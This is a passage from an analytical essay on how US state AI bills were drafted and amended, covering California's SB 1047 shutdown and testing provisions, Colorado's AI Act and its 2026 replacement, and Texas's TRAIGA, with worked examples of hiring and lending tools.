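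The shutdown duty caused much more trouble. Before training a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of it and all its copies. But anyone can download the weights of an openly released model and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot switch those copies off. An early version of the bill referred to computers in the control of "a person", which could mean any person. Under that reading, nobody could lawfully release a large open model.

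Mowshowitz thought the bill had never meant to cover copies in other people's hands. Wiener's first fix limited the duty to machines controlled by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models covered by "a license that was not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and that the parties had not negotiated separately. This seems to describe a standard open-source licence, which is the same for everyone, but few programmers would have recognised it from this wording. The Chamber complained that the exclusion was needlessly hard to interpret, and the committee agreed.

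The committee's much simpler version limited the shutdown duty to copies "controlled by a developer". Sharp and Tosney explained that developers could build the shutdown into their hardware, so the models people downloaded would contain no kill switch.

But the new definition also contained an error. It defined a full shutdown as stopping "any of" the training, the model, or the copies that the developer controlled. Under a literal reading, a developer that could stop only the training would have complied. The final text uses "all of" instead, and it includes the model, like its copies, only if the developer controls it.

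The repair also weakened the bill's safety protections. Mowshowitz pointed out that the bill excused open models from the duty because nobody can shut them down. This was a policy choice, and Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, defended it at the hearing. She expected developers to test a model before releasing it and accepted that they could not control it afterwards.

### The August amendments

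The committee had worked mostly on the wording. The next round of amendments, which Wiener announced on 15 August, changed the policy much more, in large part because of one company's letter.

On 23 July Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, wrote to the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes. Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies liable if a catastrophe happened instead of prescribing safety measures. It had relevant experience from applying its own safety plan to two product launches, but it also had an interest in the outcome because the bill would regulate it.

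Nathan Calvin gave a reason for each amendment in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which he wrote on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill.

| Before | After | Who had objected | Repair or narrower policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers specify their tests before training | They record the tests before release | Anthropic | Repair |
| Safety plans give "reasonable assurance" | Developers take "reasonable care" | Anthropic wanted "reasonable care" as the test of liability | Some of each |
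| The state can seek penalties before any harm | Penalties require harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic | Narrower policy, possibly also a repair |
| A new Frontier Model Division oversees developers | An existing agency takes over its main duties | California Chamber of Commerce, Anthropic | Narrower policy |
| Developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices | No such duty | Startups and larger companies, according to Calvin | Narrower policy |
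| Developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury | They submit an ordinary statement | California Chamber of Commerce, Anthropic | Narrower policy |

The duty to specify tests before training is the clearest error in the table. In June the committee removed another duty that required companies to predict the future, but kept this one. Anthropic objected that a training run can last several months, and that a company cannot describe every test in reproducible detail before the run starts. Calvin, a sponsor of the bill, conceded that "it might not be possible to specify tests upfront".

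Anthropic found a second catch-22, which the committee seems to have created. The earlier text required an assessment before a model's "commercial, public, or widespread use". The committee's version required one before "using" the model at all, or making it available to the public, but nobody can assess a model without using it. Anthropic warned that the bill might forbid outsiders to test a model that had not already passed its tests. The final text exempts training and "reasonable evaluation".

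The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" is harder to classify because it made the duty both clearer and easier to meet. The bill's only explanation of "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary test in negligence cases, so courts have long experience of applying it. The new duty was easier to meet because it concerned the developer's conduct rather than the result. A company that tested its model thoroughly but missed a danger might have taken reasonable care without having given much assurance.

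The California Chamber of Commerce found the new standard vague as well. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members on 23 August, it asked whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model if it could not totally eliminate the possibility of a critical harm. It could, just as a car maker can take reasonable care while knowing that some buyers will drive drunk. Mowshowitz also noted in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill did not require developers to prevent every harm.

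Anthropic read the July text as letting the state sue for large sums even if nothing had gone wrong. For a model that cost $100 million to train, excluding labour, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. But Wiener, the bill's author, had told the June hearing that the attorney general could sue "only if a catastrophic harm has happened" and the developer had skipped its safety evaluation. He was probably simplifying to win votes. Even the final bill let the attorney general seek a court order before any harm had occurred. If he meant the statement literally, the July text did not do what he intended, and the August change partly corrected it.

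The removal of the Frontier Model Division had nothing to do with faulty wording. Anthropic objected that the new regulator would have a broad, vague mandate and no experience building frontier models. Jacqui Irwin, an Assembly member who had worked on cybersecurity, had warned in June that the state would struggle to hire the experts. Calvin attributed the removal to worries about bureaucracy.

No one identified a fault in the wording of the pricing rule either. Calvin mentioned "unintended consequences" without naming any. Wiener had presented the rule in June as a way to help startups get computing power. Anthropic, which sells access to its own models, correctly said that the rule had nothing to do with catastrophes, but legislators may put two aims in one bill.

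Wiener did not accept all of Anthropic's proposed changes. The bill still gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than the 15 days Anthropic wanted, and still required cloud companies to collect information about their customers. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new bill as "halfway" between the original and the version it had proposed. It now thought the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks, though it wasn't certain.

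### What nobody fixed

Some errors remained in the bill the legislature sent to Newsom. The August amendments prohibited auditors from lying in their reports and set penalties for those who did. The ban is in paragraph (7), but the penalty clause cites paragraph (6), which requires developers to publish the reports. Probably someone inserted a paragraph and forgot to update the reference. The mistake might not have mattered, because another part of the clause punishes auditors for intentional violations of the other paragraphs. But the clause sets the maximum penalty for a first violation only for operators of computing clusters, so an auditor could not tell what the penalty for a first violation would be.

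The whistleblower protection has a similar fault. An employee harmed by a violation of "this subdivision" may ask a court for help, but that subdivision forbids nothing, because the ban on retaliation is in the previous one. A judge would surely have understood what the legislature meant.

In March, the Chamber asked whether the party that "operates" a computing cluster is the owner of the machines, the owner of the software that runs them, or the customer who rents them. The operator had to check customers' identities and keep records for seven years. The final text never defines "operates", though it defines "computing cluster" in detail.

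The Chamber's own letters contained leftover text too. In its August alert, the Chamber complained that cloud companies would have to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, but the committee had changed that word to "train" in June. The Chamber repeated the old wording in September when it asked Newsom to veto the bill.

### Bad drafting, or good editing?

The drafting was arguably poor. On 26 March, the Chamber explained the problem with judging untrained models. The legislature took twelve weeks to remove the provision, and during that time the Senate passed the bill almost unanimously. A careful lawyer could have spotted several of the other defects without technical knowledge, such as a definition that merely pointed to another definition.

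By then, Anthropic was close to supporting the bill. It thought the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents had "underrated" the danger of burdensome or illogical rules "until very late in the process".

The reply to this criticism is that legislative committees exist to find such mistakes, and the second chamber corrected nearly all the defects described above before the bill could take effect. Wiener had also sought comments early. He told the June hearing that he had published an outline of the bill in September 2023, which he had never done before, and that it drew little response. Most of the detailed feedback arrived the following spring. The senior Democrat on the U.S. House science committee did not write to him until 7 August, explaining that she had not expected the bill to move quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

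The reply is mostly convincing, since a first draft on a new subject will contain errors and California's process found many of them. But the review was rushed. Joe Patterson, the privacy committee's Republican vice chair, said that the day before the hearing he had seen people outside his office trying to work out what the amendments did. The Chamber's lobbyist had not finished reading them. Bauer-Kahan apologised for the timing and said her staff had been "sending emails long into the night". She hoped they had produced a bill "that people can actually follow". They mostly had, but with a few more days they might have caught the problem with the wording about "using" a model and the shutdown definition that said "any" instead of "all".

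The errors about testing bear most directly on expertise, because spotting them required knowing that developers discover a model's abilities after training it and revise their tests as they go. SB 1047 had sponsors who specialised in AI safety, but the bill still contained these errors. The people who caught them worked for the companies the bill would regulate or for those companies' trade associations.

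Those same opponents also described policies they disliked as though they were drafting errors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener on 2 August that the bill "as currently drafted" would not achieve its goals, and then warned of lost investment and obstacles to a competitive industry, objections that better drafting could not have resolved.

In its August alert, the Chamber acknowledged that the amendments had dealt with perjury and the timing of training, but insisted that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could save the bill. On 19 August, members of Congress who opposed the bill credited the amendments with adding "flexibility and clarity" but still objected to the bill's "underlying construct" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

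### Passage and veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it held developers responsible for what others did with their models and measured computing power instead of capability.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His objection to its size test did not involve the wording that the committees had spent the summer correcting. That month he also convened a group of experts to advise the state on frontier models, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener drew on the group's recommendations when he wrote SB 53 the following year.

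## Why did Colorado replace its AI Act before it took effect?

California's committees corrected most of SB 1047's errors before the bill reached the governor. Colorado passed its AI Act, SB 24-205, in 28 days, and serious debate about its wording began only after Governor Jared Polis had signed it. After two years of debate, the legislature replaced the entire text in May 2026.

### Twenty-eight days in 2024

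Within those 28 days, a Senate committee replaced the bill's entire text, and Senator Robert Rodriguez then proposed replacing it again on the Senate floor. This second rewrite, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment*, still had a drafting flaw. It defined "algorithmic discrimination" as any condition in which using an AI system "materially increases the risk of an unlawful differential treatment or impact" on people with a protected trait, such as race or age. It also would have required companies to guard against foreseeable "risks of algorithmic discrimination", even though the definition already covered risk.

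Legislators fixed this before the final vote. The enacted definition covered only uses of AI that actually result in unlawful treatment or impact. It appears as struck-out text in a failed 2025 bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*.

Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 and criticised its policy the same day. In his signing statement he complained of a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. He also questioned regulating the results of using AI whether or not anyone had meant to discriminate. In June he and others published a letter about the need to "minimize unintended consequences", which xAI (2026) quoted in its lawsuit against the state.

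### The first act and a hiring tool

The act's main duties applied to "high-risk" systems. A system was high-risk if it "makes, or is a substantial factor in making" a consequential decision, so a company had to apply two more definitions to find out whether the law covered its software. A decision was consequential if it had a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a person got something important, such as a job or a loan, or on what terms. A factor was substantial if it "assists in making" the decision, "is capable of altering the outcome" and comes from an AI system.

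Suppose 400 people apply to run one of a supermarket chain's shops. Software ranks them, and a manager reviews the ranking and picks someone. Hiring is a consequential decision. The ranking helps the manager, it could change whom she picks, and AI produced it, so the software is high-risk. This is true even if she reads all 400 applications and would have picked the same person anyway, because the ranking was still *capable* of altering the outcome.

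The test therefore gave a clear answer in this case, though the word "substantial" might lead a reader to expect a different one. A substantial factor ordinarily carries a lot of weight, but under the act a minor one would be enough, since almost anything can tip a close decision. If legislators meant the law to reach that far, a company that objected was disagreeing with the policy rather than the drafting.

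The act was less clear about borderline cases, such as software that only summarises each application in three lines. A summary helps the manager, and it can alter the outcome by leaving out an applicant's best job. But the act exempted software intended for a "narrow procedural task" without explaining the phrase, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether summarising is one.

Another exemption had no effect. The act exempted a list of technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers, from the high-risk category unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. But a tool that did neither was already outside that category. A business owner who saw "spreadsheets" on the list could wrongly conclude that every use of them was exempt.

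The duty to prevent discrimination was harder to apply. If the ranking software marks applicants down for gaps in their employment, mothers who took time off rank lower. This is a differential impact even though nobody intended it, but the act covered it only if it was "unlawful". Under federal employment law, an employer can sometimes defend such a practice by showing that the job requires it, and the word "unlawful" seems to bring that defence into the Colorado act. Yet the act's list of protected traits also included limited proficiency in English, which the main federal employment statute does not list, so it was unclear which law would make a differential impact on that ground unlawful. Readers could therefore disagree about whether the act only reinforced existing discrimination law or set a new standard.

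Applicants whom the manager rejected also had a right to correct wrong data and appeal, but this right was difficult to honour. If the chain had already filled its only vacancy, a successful appeal might achieve nothing unless the chain dismissed the person it had just hired.

### The failed repair of 2025

When Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force reported in February 2025, its members were still firmly divided over the duty of care and the exemption for small businesses. A bill to amend the act followed that spring.

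Some of the changes would have fixed flaws in the act. The Colorado General Assembly's 2025 bill would have settled the argument about the word "unlawful" by redefining algorithmic discrimination as a violation of an existing anti-discrimination law, and it named six statutes as examples. It also gave examples of narrow procedural tasks, such as renaming files and detecting duplicate applications, and defined an "adverse" decision, a term on which several duties depended. It would have removed the right of appeal when approving one person necessarily meant rejecting another, as with applicants for a single job.

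Other changes would have weakened the law. The bill would have abolished the duty of reasonable care, the centre of the 2024 act, and the duty to report risks of discrimination to the attorney general. It would have exempted certain start-ups with annual revenue under $5 million, and excused employers from some duties if they used the software only to recruit outside candidates and made certain disclosures. For some purposes it would also have replaced "substantial factor" with "principal basis". Under that test, the supermarket's manager could argue that her own judgement was the principal basis for the decision and that the ranking was only an aid.

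Consumers would also have benefited, because companies would have had to give them more information and assess whether a system was likely to break labour or privacy laws.

One of the attempted repairs would have made the law worse. The 2025 bill moved the exemption for narrow procedural tasks into the list that applied only to tools that were not a substantial factor in a decision. The exemption had some effect in the 2024 act, but under the bill it would have had none, just like the exemption for calculators.

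The bill failed in May 2025. That month, according to xAI's complaint, Governor Polis, who had signed the act, and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce it, asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027. A U.S. senator, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver joined the request. In a special session in August, the legislature moved the effective date only from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

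A working group began writing a replacement that autumn, and its framework became the basis of the new law, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the law as a compromise between people who wanted more consumer protection and people who feared the cost to companies.

### The replacement

Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 on 7 May, and the House passed it 57 to 6 on 9 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly. Legislators adopted six amendments, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May.

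The new act drops the duty of care, the yearly impact assessments and the term "algorithmic discrimination". Instead, companies must tell people when an automated tool will help decide something important about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". That qualification partly solves the problem of reconsidering a rejected applicant when there was only one vacancy.

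The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, also changes the test for coverage. It covers a tool only if the tool is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The tool's output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning one that is not too small to matter, and it must also affect the outcome. The new test therefore seems to require that the output actually changed the result, whereas the old test required that it could.

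| What the manager does | 2024: "substantial factor" | 2026: "materially influence" |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the 20 applications ranked highest | Covered | Covered |
| Reads all 400 with the ranking beside her | Covered | Covered if the ranking affected her choice |
| Reads all 400, makes her choice, then finds that the ranking agrees | Arguably covered, since she could have changed her mind | Probably not covered |
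| Has software sort the applications by date of arrival | Probably exempt | Exempt |

The two acts differ most in the third row, where the new wording is also weakest. The new act requires the output to affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending" or otherwise altering "how a consequential decision is made". But software can alter how the manager makes a decision without changing whom she hires, and the text supports two readings. A lawyer for a rejected applicant could argue that ranking is on the list, so software that ranks people affects the outcome by definition. The supermarket's lawyer would reply that the ranking must have changed who got the job.

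The legislature evidently expected the phrase to cause trouble, because it expressly authorized the attorney general to clarify it with presumptions, examples and "objective indicators". The attorney general's department gets $46,190 for the first year to carry out the whole act, on the assumption that it will need another 0.4 of an employee.

### What the new act cleared up, and its own mistakes

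The new list of excluded technologies covers calculators, databases and spell-checkers unconditionally, and spreadsheets if a human has to analyse them and they don't use machine learning. The unconditional exclusions may have opened a small loophole, since the act doesn't define "calculator" or "database", and a company might describe a simple scoring tool as either.

The exemptions for whole industries are also clearer. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes the 2024 act's protections for health care, insurers and lenders as "absent or underdeveloped". "Underdeveloped" is fairer, because the act did exempt insurers, banks and some medical uses. But it exempted AI-generated health-care recommendations only if they were not high-risk, and most of its duties applied only to high-risk systems anyway. The new act exempts most organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except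 when they make employment decisions. It also lets lenders rely on the notices they already send under federal credit law, if those notices contain what Colorado requires.

Even this repair has an odd consequence, because the health-care exemption covers the act's enforcement section, which gives organisations 60 days to correct a violation. Health-care organisations still have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technology. Read literally, the act gives a hospital that forgets this notice no right to the grace period that a bank would get.

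The text also contains more obvious drafting errors. For example, the definition of "consequential decision" lists spreadsheets among its exclusions, although a spreadsheet isn't a decision. The drafters seem to have copied the item from the list of excluded technologies, and the error does no harm.

The act also uses its central phrase, "materially influence", in places where the definition cannot fit. The phrase is defined to mean that the output of an automated tool affects a consequential decision. But the definition of "consequential decision" excludes routine processes that do not "materially influence" a person's eligibility for a service, so each term depends partly on the other. Elsewhere the act refers to bug fixes that do not "materially influence" a tool's performance, where the defined meaning makes no sense. A court could give the phrase its ordinary meaning where necessary,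 because the definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires". Such drafting is still careless in a phrase that decides whom the law covers.

A wrong subsection number near the end could matter more. The legislature wanted the attorney general to start writing rules at once, so it listed a few provisions that took effect on signing. The list includes section 6-1-1706(6), which is about adding parties to a lawsuit. The legislature almost certainly meant to cite subsection (5), which contains the general power to make rules, including rules about "materially influence". On a literal reading, that power does not begin until 1 January 2027.

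The attorney general drafted rules anyway, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) cites subsection (5) as one source of authority. The department probably has enough authority without it, because two narrower rule-making duties did take effect on signing and the draft also relies on an older, general power under consumer protection law. But the narrower duties concern notices and consumer rights, so a company could argue that the department lacked authority to make the rule on "materially influence".

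### Who is liable when the tool discriminates?

The new act sets rules for lawsuits under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws. If the supermarket's ranking software discriminates, a court must divide the fault between the supermarket and the software company according to what each did wrong. The software company is liable only if the supermarket used the product in a way the company intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, except that the software company can if the supermarket misused the product.

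The 2024 act already spared developers responsibility for uses they didn't intend, because it required them to protect people only from risks "arising from the intended and contracted uses" of their systems. Davis Wright Tremaine is therefore misleading when it writes that developers are now generally not liable for unintended uses and calls this "a significant change." The limit does now apply to a different kind of case. In the 2024 act it applied to a new duty that the attorney general would enforce, while in the replacement it applies to discrimination suits under laws that existed before either act. The division of fault and the rule on contracts, however, are new.

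Small mistakes are common in writing about these acts. The same firm's summary refers to notices from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission where the act refers to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which does not cover hiring. In the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), the attorney general's own staff misnumbered the repealed act as SB 24-204.

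### The fight over the rules

In its revised draft of 6 October, the department chose the second of its two proposed standards for when a factor is too small to matter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed this choice but considers a presumption that the draft kept too broad. According to Crenshaw, the draft presumes that a tool materially influenced a decision if the tool's output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the output was "consistent with the outcome". The company can rebut this by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

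Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, and he has a point. In the earlier example, the manager reads all 400 applications and makes her choice before looking at the ranking. If the ranking matches her choice, the presumption applies even though the software didn't affect her decision. The more accurate the software is, the more often this will happen.

The effect could be large even when she disagrees with the software. If she hires the applicant ranked 30th, she rejects all 370 people the software ranked lower, so the ranking is arguably consistent with the outcome for each of them. Unless the chain can rebut the presumption, it owes all 370 an explanation.

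But only the company knows how its manager reached her decision. Without a presumption, the attorney general would have to prove how she decided, and any employer could avoid the law by saying that she had used her own judgement. The legislature also expressly allowed presumptions, so Crenshaw's complaint that the rule goes beyond the statute is weaker than his complaint that it is a bad rule.

Some of the Chamber's other readings of the act are selective. The act requires a human reviewer to be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output". Crenshaw writes that it requires only the training and the authority.

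His argument about data is stronger. The draft would make the supermarket name every source of the personal data its software used, on the presumption that the chain knows where its suppliers got their data. The Chamber calls this infeasible and would prefer to disclose categories, such as "public records". The act weakens that argument because it requires companies to disclose "sources" as well as categories. But it requires this only to the extent that the developer has given the company the information. That qualification supports the Chamber's objection to the presumption better than anything in its letter, which quotes the provision but stops just before the qualification.

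The Chamber also wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general has said only that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. At a hearing on 26 October, technology and banking groups also asked for more time and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The consumer and privacy groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

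### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the first act was due to take effect. It made six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, including that the act would force it to promote the state's views on matters such as racial justice. The company also objected that the act exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" from its definition of discrimination.

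The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. This was its first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that a duty to prevent unintended disparities would force companies to adjust their software by race and sex, and that this was itself discrimination.

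These were attacks on what the act set out to do, so better drafting would not have answered them. The exception is vagueness, which *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, lists among xAI's claims. A law is unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it forbids, so a ruling for xAI on this claim would have been strong evidence of bad drafting.

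No court has ruled on it, because the order of 27 April suspended the case. The order also bars Weiser from enforcing the first act, or any replacement passed in that session, against violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction. Such an injunction would block the law while the case continues.

The order is also ambiguous about when xAI must file its motion. The deadline is within 28 days of the "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation" that replaces or amends it. Davis Wright Tremaine took this to mean 28 days after the new legislation, which made the deadline 11 June, and the news site HR Dive (2026) read it in much the same way. It can also mean 28 days after the state adopts rules under either law, and the parties evidently read it this way. By 16 November xAI had filed no motion, and the docket showed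 no sign that anyone thought it was late.

The new act still takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) confirmed on 20 November. But if Weiser adopts the rules on the last day the act allows, which is also 1 January, xAI will have until 29 January to file. Companies will then have duties that the attorney general cannot yet enforce. The order also doesn't specify what happens if xAI does not file. xAI may have less reason to file now that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the exemption for diversity efforts are gone.

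### Bad wording or political pressure?

The effort to rewrite the act began before xAI's lawsuit. Polis had asked for changes nearly two years before the suit, and the working group started months before it. Federal pressure may still have helped the bill pass. In April 2026, concern was growing that efforts to amend the act would not succeed before it took effect, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). A month later, the replacement passed almost unanimously.

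The 2024 act was badly drafted in places: it had an exemption that had no effect, an unclear definition of discrimination, and a right of appeal that could be useless in the most common kind of hiring. But a legislature could fix these faults in a few pages, for example by defining the word "adverse", without abolishing the duty of care. The 2025 bill would have fixed most of them.

In 2026 the legislature mostly removed policy requirements: the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes. Businesses objected to these because they were expensive, and the Trump administration objected to their aim. These objections, along with Governor Polis's, explain the repeal better than the quality of the drafting does.

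The two explanations partly overlap. Unclear definitions make a law more expensive and increase opposition to it, because a company that cannot tell whether the law covers its software has to pay lawyers to find out or comply just in case. The timetable in 2024 was also so short that much of the bargaining took place after the act had passed, when every proposal to correct its wording was a chance to reopen the policy. The 2026 act followed months of negotiation, but legislators had only 11 days with the bill itself, and nobody noticed that it cited the wrong subsection.

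## Why did Texas drop most of its first bill?

Texas had most of the argument over its AI bill's wording before passing it, whereas Colorado argued after passing its AI Act. Giovanni Capriglione, TRAIGA's author, asked the public for ideas in January 2024 and later that year emailed a 41-page draft to interested groups, according to GovTech. In December he filed a revised version, HB 1709. The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) reported that HB 1709 never reached a House committee. In March 2025 he replaced it with HB 149.

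### The three versions

Capriglione's draft *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* and HB 1709 both put duties on companies whose AI systems helped make important decisions about people. HB 149 consists mostly of bans on a few intentional misuses of AI. The Texas Legislature publishes HB 1709 and HB 149, and the last column gives HB 149 as enacted.

| | Draft, 2024 | HB 1709, December 2024 | HB 149, as enacted |
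|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a "contributing factor" in one | AI that is a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision | No such category |
| Impact assessments | Twice a year | Once a year | None |
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent unlawful treatment or impact | Reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination | Ban on intentional unlawful discrimination |
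| Banned uses | Hidden manipulation, social scoring, inferring traits such as race from biometric data, reading emotions without consent, unlawful sexual images | Mostly the same, without the ban on reading emotions | Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime; infringing constitutional rights; certain sexual material |
| Government use | No separate bans | No separate bans | Agencies must disclose chatbots; no social scoring; limits on biometric identification |
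| Sandbox | Up to 36 months; bans still apply | Same | Same, and without the usual licences |
| Fines per violation | $5,000–$10,000, or $40,000–$100,000 for banned uses | $50,000–$100,000, or $80,000–$200,000 for banned uses | $10,000–$12,000 if curable, $80,000–$200,000 if not |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, over banned uses | No | No |

Capriglione had already narrowed the bill before he filed it. In the draft, a "contributing factor" could be almost anything the decision-maker was supposed to consider. In HB 1709, a "substantial factor" had to be both likely to alter the outcome and "weighed more heavily than any other factor". That was a much harder test than Colorado's, under which a minor factor could count.

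Some changes made the rules stricter for business. The minimum fine for failing to correct an ordinary violation rose tenfold between the draft and HB 1709. HB 149 then dropped HB 1709's exemption for small businesses, so it applies to companies of any size.

### Who objected, and to what

The best-known complaint was that HB 1709 imitated the European Union's AI Act. Its banned uses resembled the European ones, though its duties for high-risk systems were closer to Colorado's. Critics said European regulation was bureaucratic and had held back European technology companies, according to the law firm Fulton Jeang's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). They were objecting to this kind of regulation, which is a separate issue from whether the bill was clearly drafted.

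Fulton Jeang did find one passage unclear. HB 1709 banned "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" that distort someone's behaviour and cause significant harm, which the firm called "swampy" language. It praised HB 149's replacement, which bans AI that intentionally encourages people to harm themselves, hurt others or commit crimes. The new wording is easier to understand but bans something different. The old rule might have covered a chatbot that tricks pensioners into buying worthless insurance, but the new one would not, because buying insurance is neither violent nor criminal.

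Free-market groups made both kinds of complaint. Texas Policy Research's *Texas Lawmakers Tackle AI* objected to "vague mandates" in the session's AI bills, their cost and the growth of state power. In *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*, the group recommended a vote against the bill unless legislators amended it substantially. McGinty (2025), in *Fiscal Note*, supports the objection to cost, estimating for the state's budget board that the bill would cost about $24.9 million by August 2027. Colorado budgeted far less for its replacement act, which, unlike HB 149, creates no sandbox or AI council.

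The Texas Civil Justice League, a business group that campaigns against litigation, had a more specific complaint about the wording of HB 149. The bill protects any group with a "characteristic, quality, belief, or status" that civil rights laws protect, and the league could not tell what that phrase added to the usual list of race, sex, religion and so on. It feared that an ambitious attorney general could use the phrase against an employer whose software rejected applicants for their opinions.

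TCJL conceded that it might be exaggerating, and it probably was. HB 149 forbids discrimination only where another law already makes it unlawful, so a vague list of groups cannot create many new violations. TCJL also objected more broadly to enforcement by lawsuit without rules setting out in advance what companies must do, and better definitions would not have met that objection.

Consumer groups had less of a presence. The Texas House's *Witness List* (2025) for the hearing on 26 March includes the Texas Association of Business, the state's insurers and TechNet, which represents technology companies, but no consumer or civil rights organisation. At the Senate hearing in May, Ann Baddour of Texas Appleseed, an advocacy group, said that the state might not notice harmful practices in the sandbox until they had hurt someone. She suggested letting the new AI council inspect participants, Texas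 Scorecard reported.

Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin, a digital rights group, told The Texas Tribune that he liked the bill's focus on "real harms" but wanted citizens to be able to sue. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised it for protecting companies from a "litigious hellscape".

Opposition softened as the bill shrank. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, testified against HB 149 in the House, but the Texas Senate's *Witness List* (2025) shows the group registered as neutral and nobody registered as opposed.

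Politics had also changed. *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), by the advocacy group TCAI, attributes the retreat to Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025, which it says emboldened technology lobbyists and unsettled Capriglione's fellow Republicans. Capriglione called the work a "delicate balancing act" between innovation and risk (NY1, 2025).

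### A lender that discriminates by accident

HB 1709 dealt largely with discrimination by AI, as Fortune (2025) noted, so an example of discrimination shows what Texas gave up. Suppose an online lender gets 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups. Its model has learned from old loans that people who move house often are more likely to default. One group moves more often than the other, and the lender approves 450 of its applicants and 600 of the other group's, though nobody intended the difference.

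Under HB 1709, a lender would first have to work out whether its model was high-risk. Suppose its loan officers give the model's score 40% of the weight, income 35% and savings 25%. The score outweighs every other factor, so the bill covers the model. But if the lender splits the score into two scores worth 20% each, income becomes the heaviest factor and the bill may no longer cover the model.

The lender would then have to decide whether the gap of 150 loans was "unlawful", a question HB 1709 left to other state and federal laws. Even before a court ruled, it would have to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination, assess the model every year and tell applicants how it used the score. If it discovered unlawful discrimination, intended or not, it would have to report it to the state and the people affected.

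HB 149 forbids the lender to build or use the model only if it does so "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate". A disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group under a rule that treats everyone alike, does not prove intent by itself. The lender has therefore not violated the act. It does not have to look for the gap or tell applicants that a model scored them. Older lending laws still apply, but TRAIGA adds nothing to them in this case.

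The change removed several definitions that would have taken lawyers a lot of work to interpret, including "high-risk", "substantial factor" and "algorithmic discrimination". It also excluded accidental discrimination, which is probably the most common kind, since few lenders set out to build a model that discriminates by race.

One reasonable argument for the new approach is that a company usually knows what it intends, so it doesn't need a consultant to find out whether the law applies to it. But outsiders don't know what the company intends, and TCAI predicted that intent would be "very hard to prove". If an analyst at the lender noticed the gap and emailed her managers, who kept the model because it made money, the attorney general could argue that the gap and the email together show intent. The lender would reply that it wanted only the profit, and HB 149 does not settle which of them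 is right.

The attorney general may never see the email. The act lets him demand documents after a consumer complains through his website, but a rejected applicant has little reason to complain if she doesn't know that a model scored her.

### The errors Texas fixed

Some of HB 1709's wording did not work. Its definition of a high-risk system excluded any system that broke one of the bill's bans, but the duty to shut down a system for breaking a ban applied only to high-risk systems. Read literally, the duty could never apply. The bill also required the deployer to stop using the system when the developer discovered the problem, even if nobody had told the deployer.

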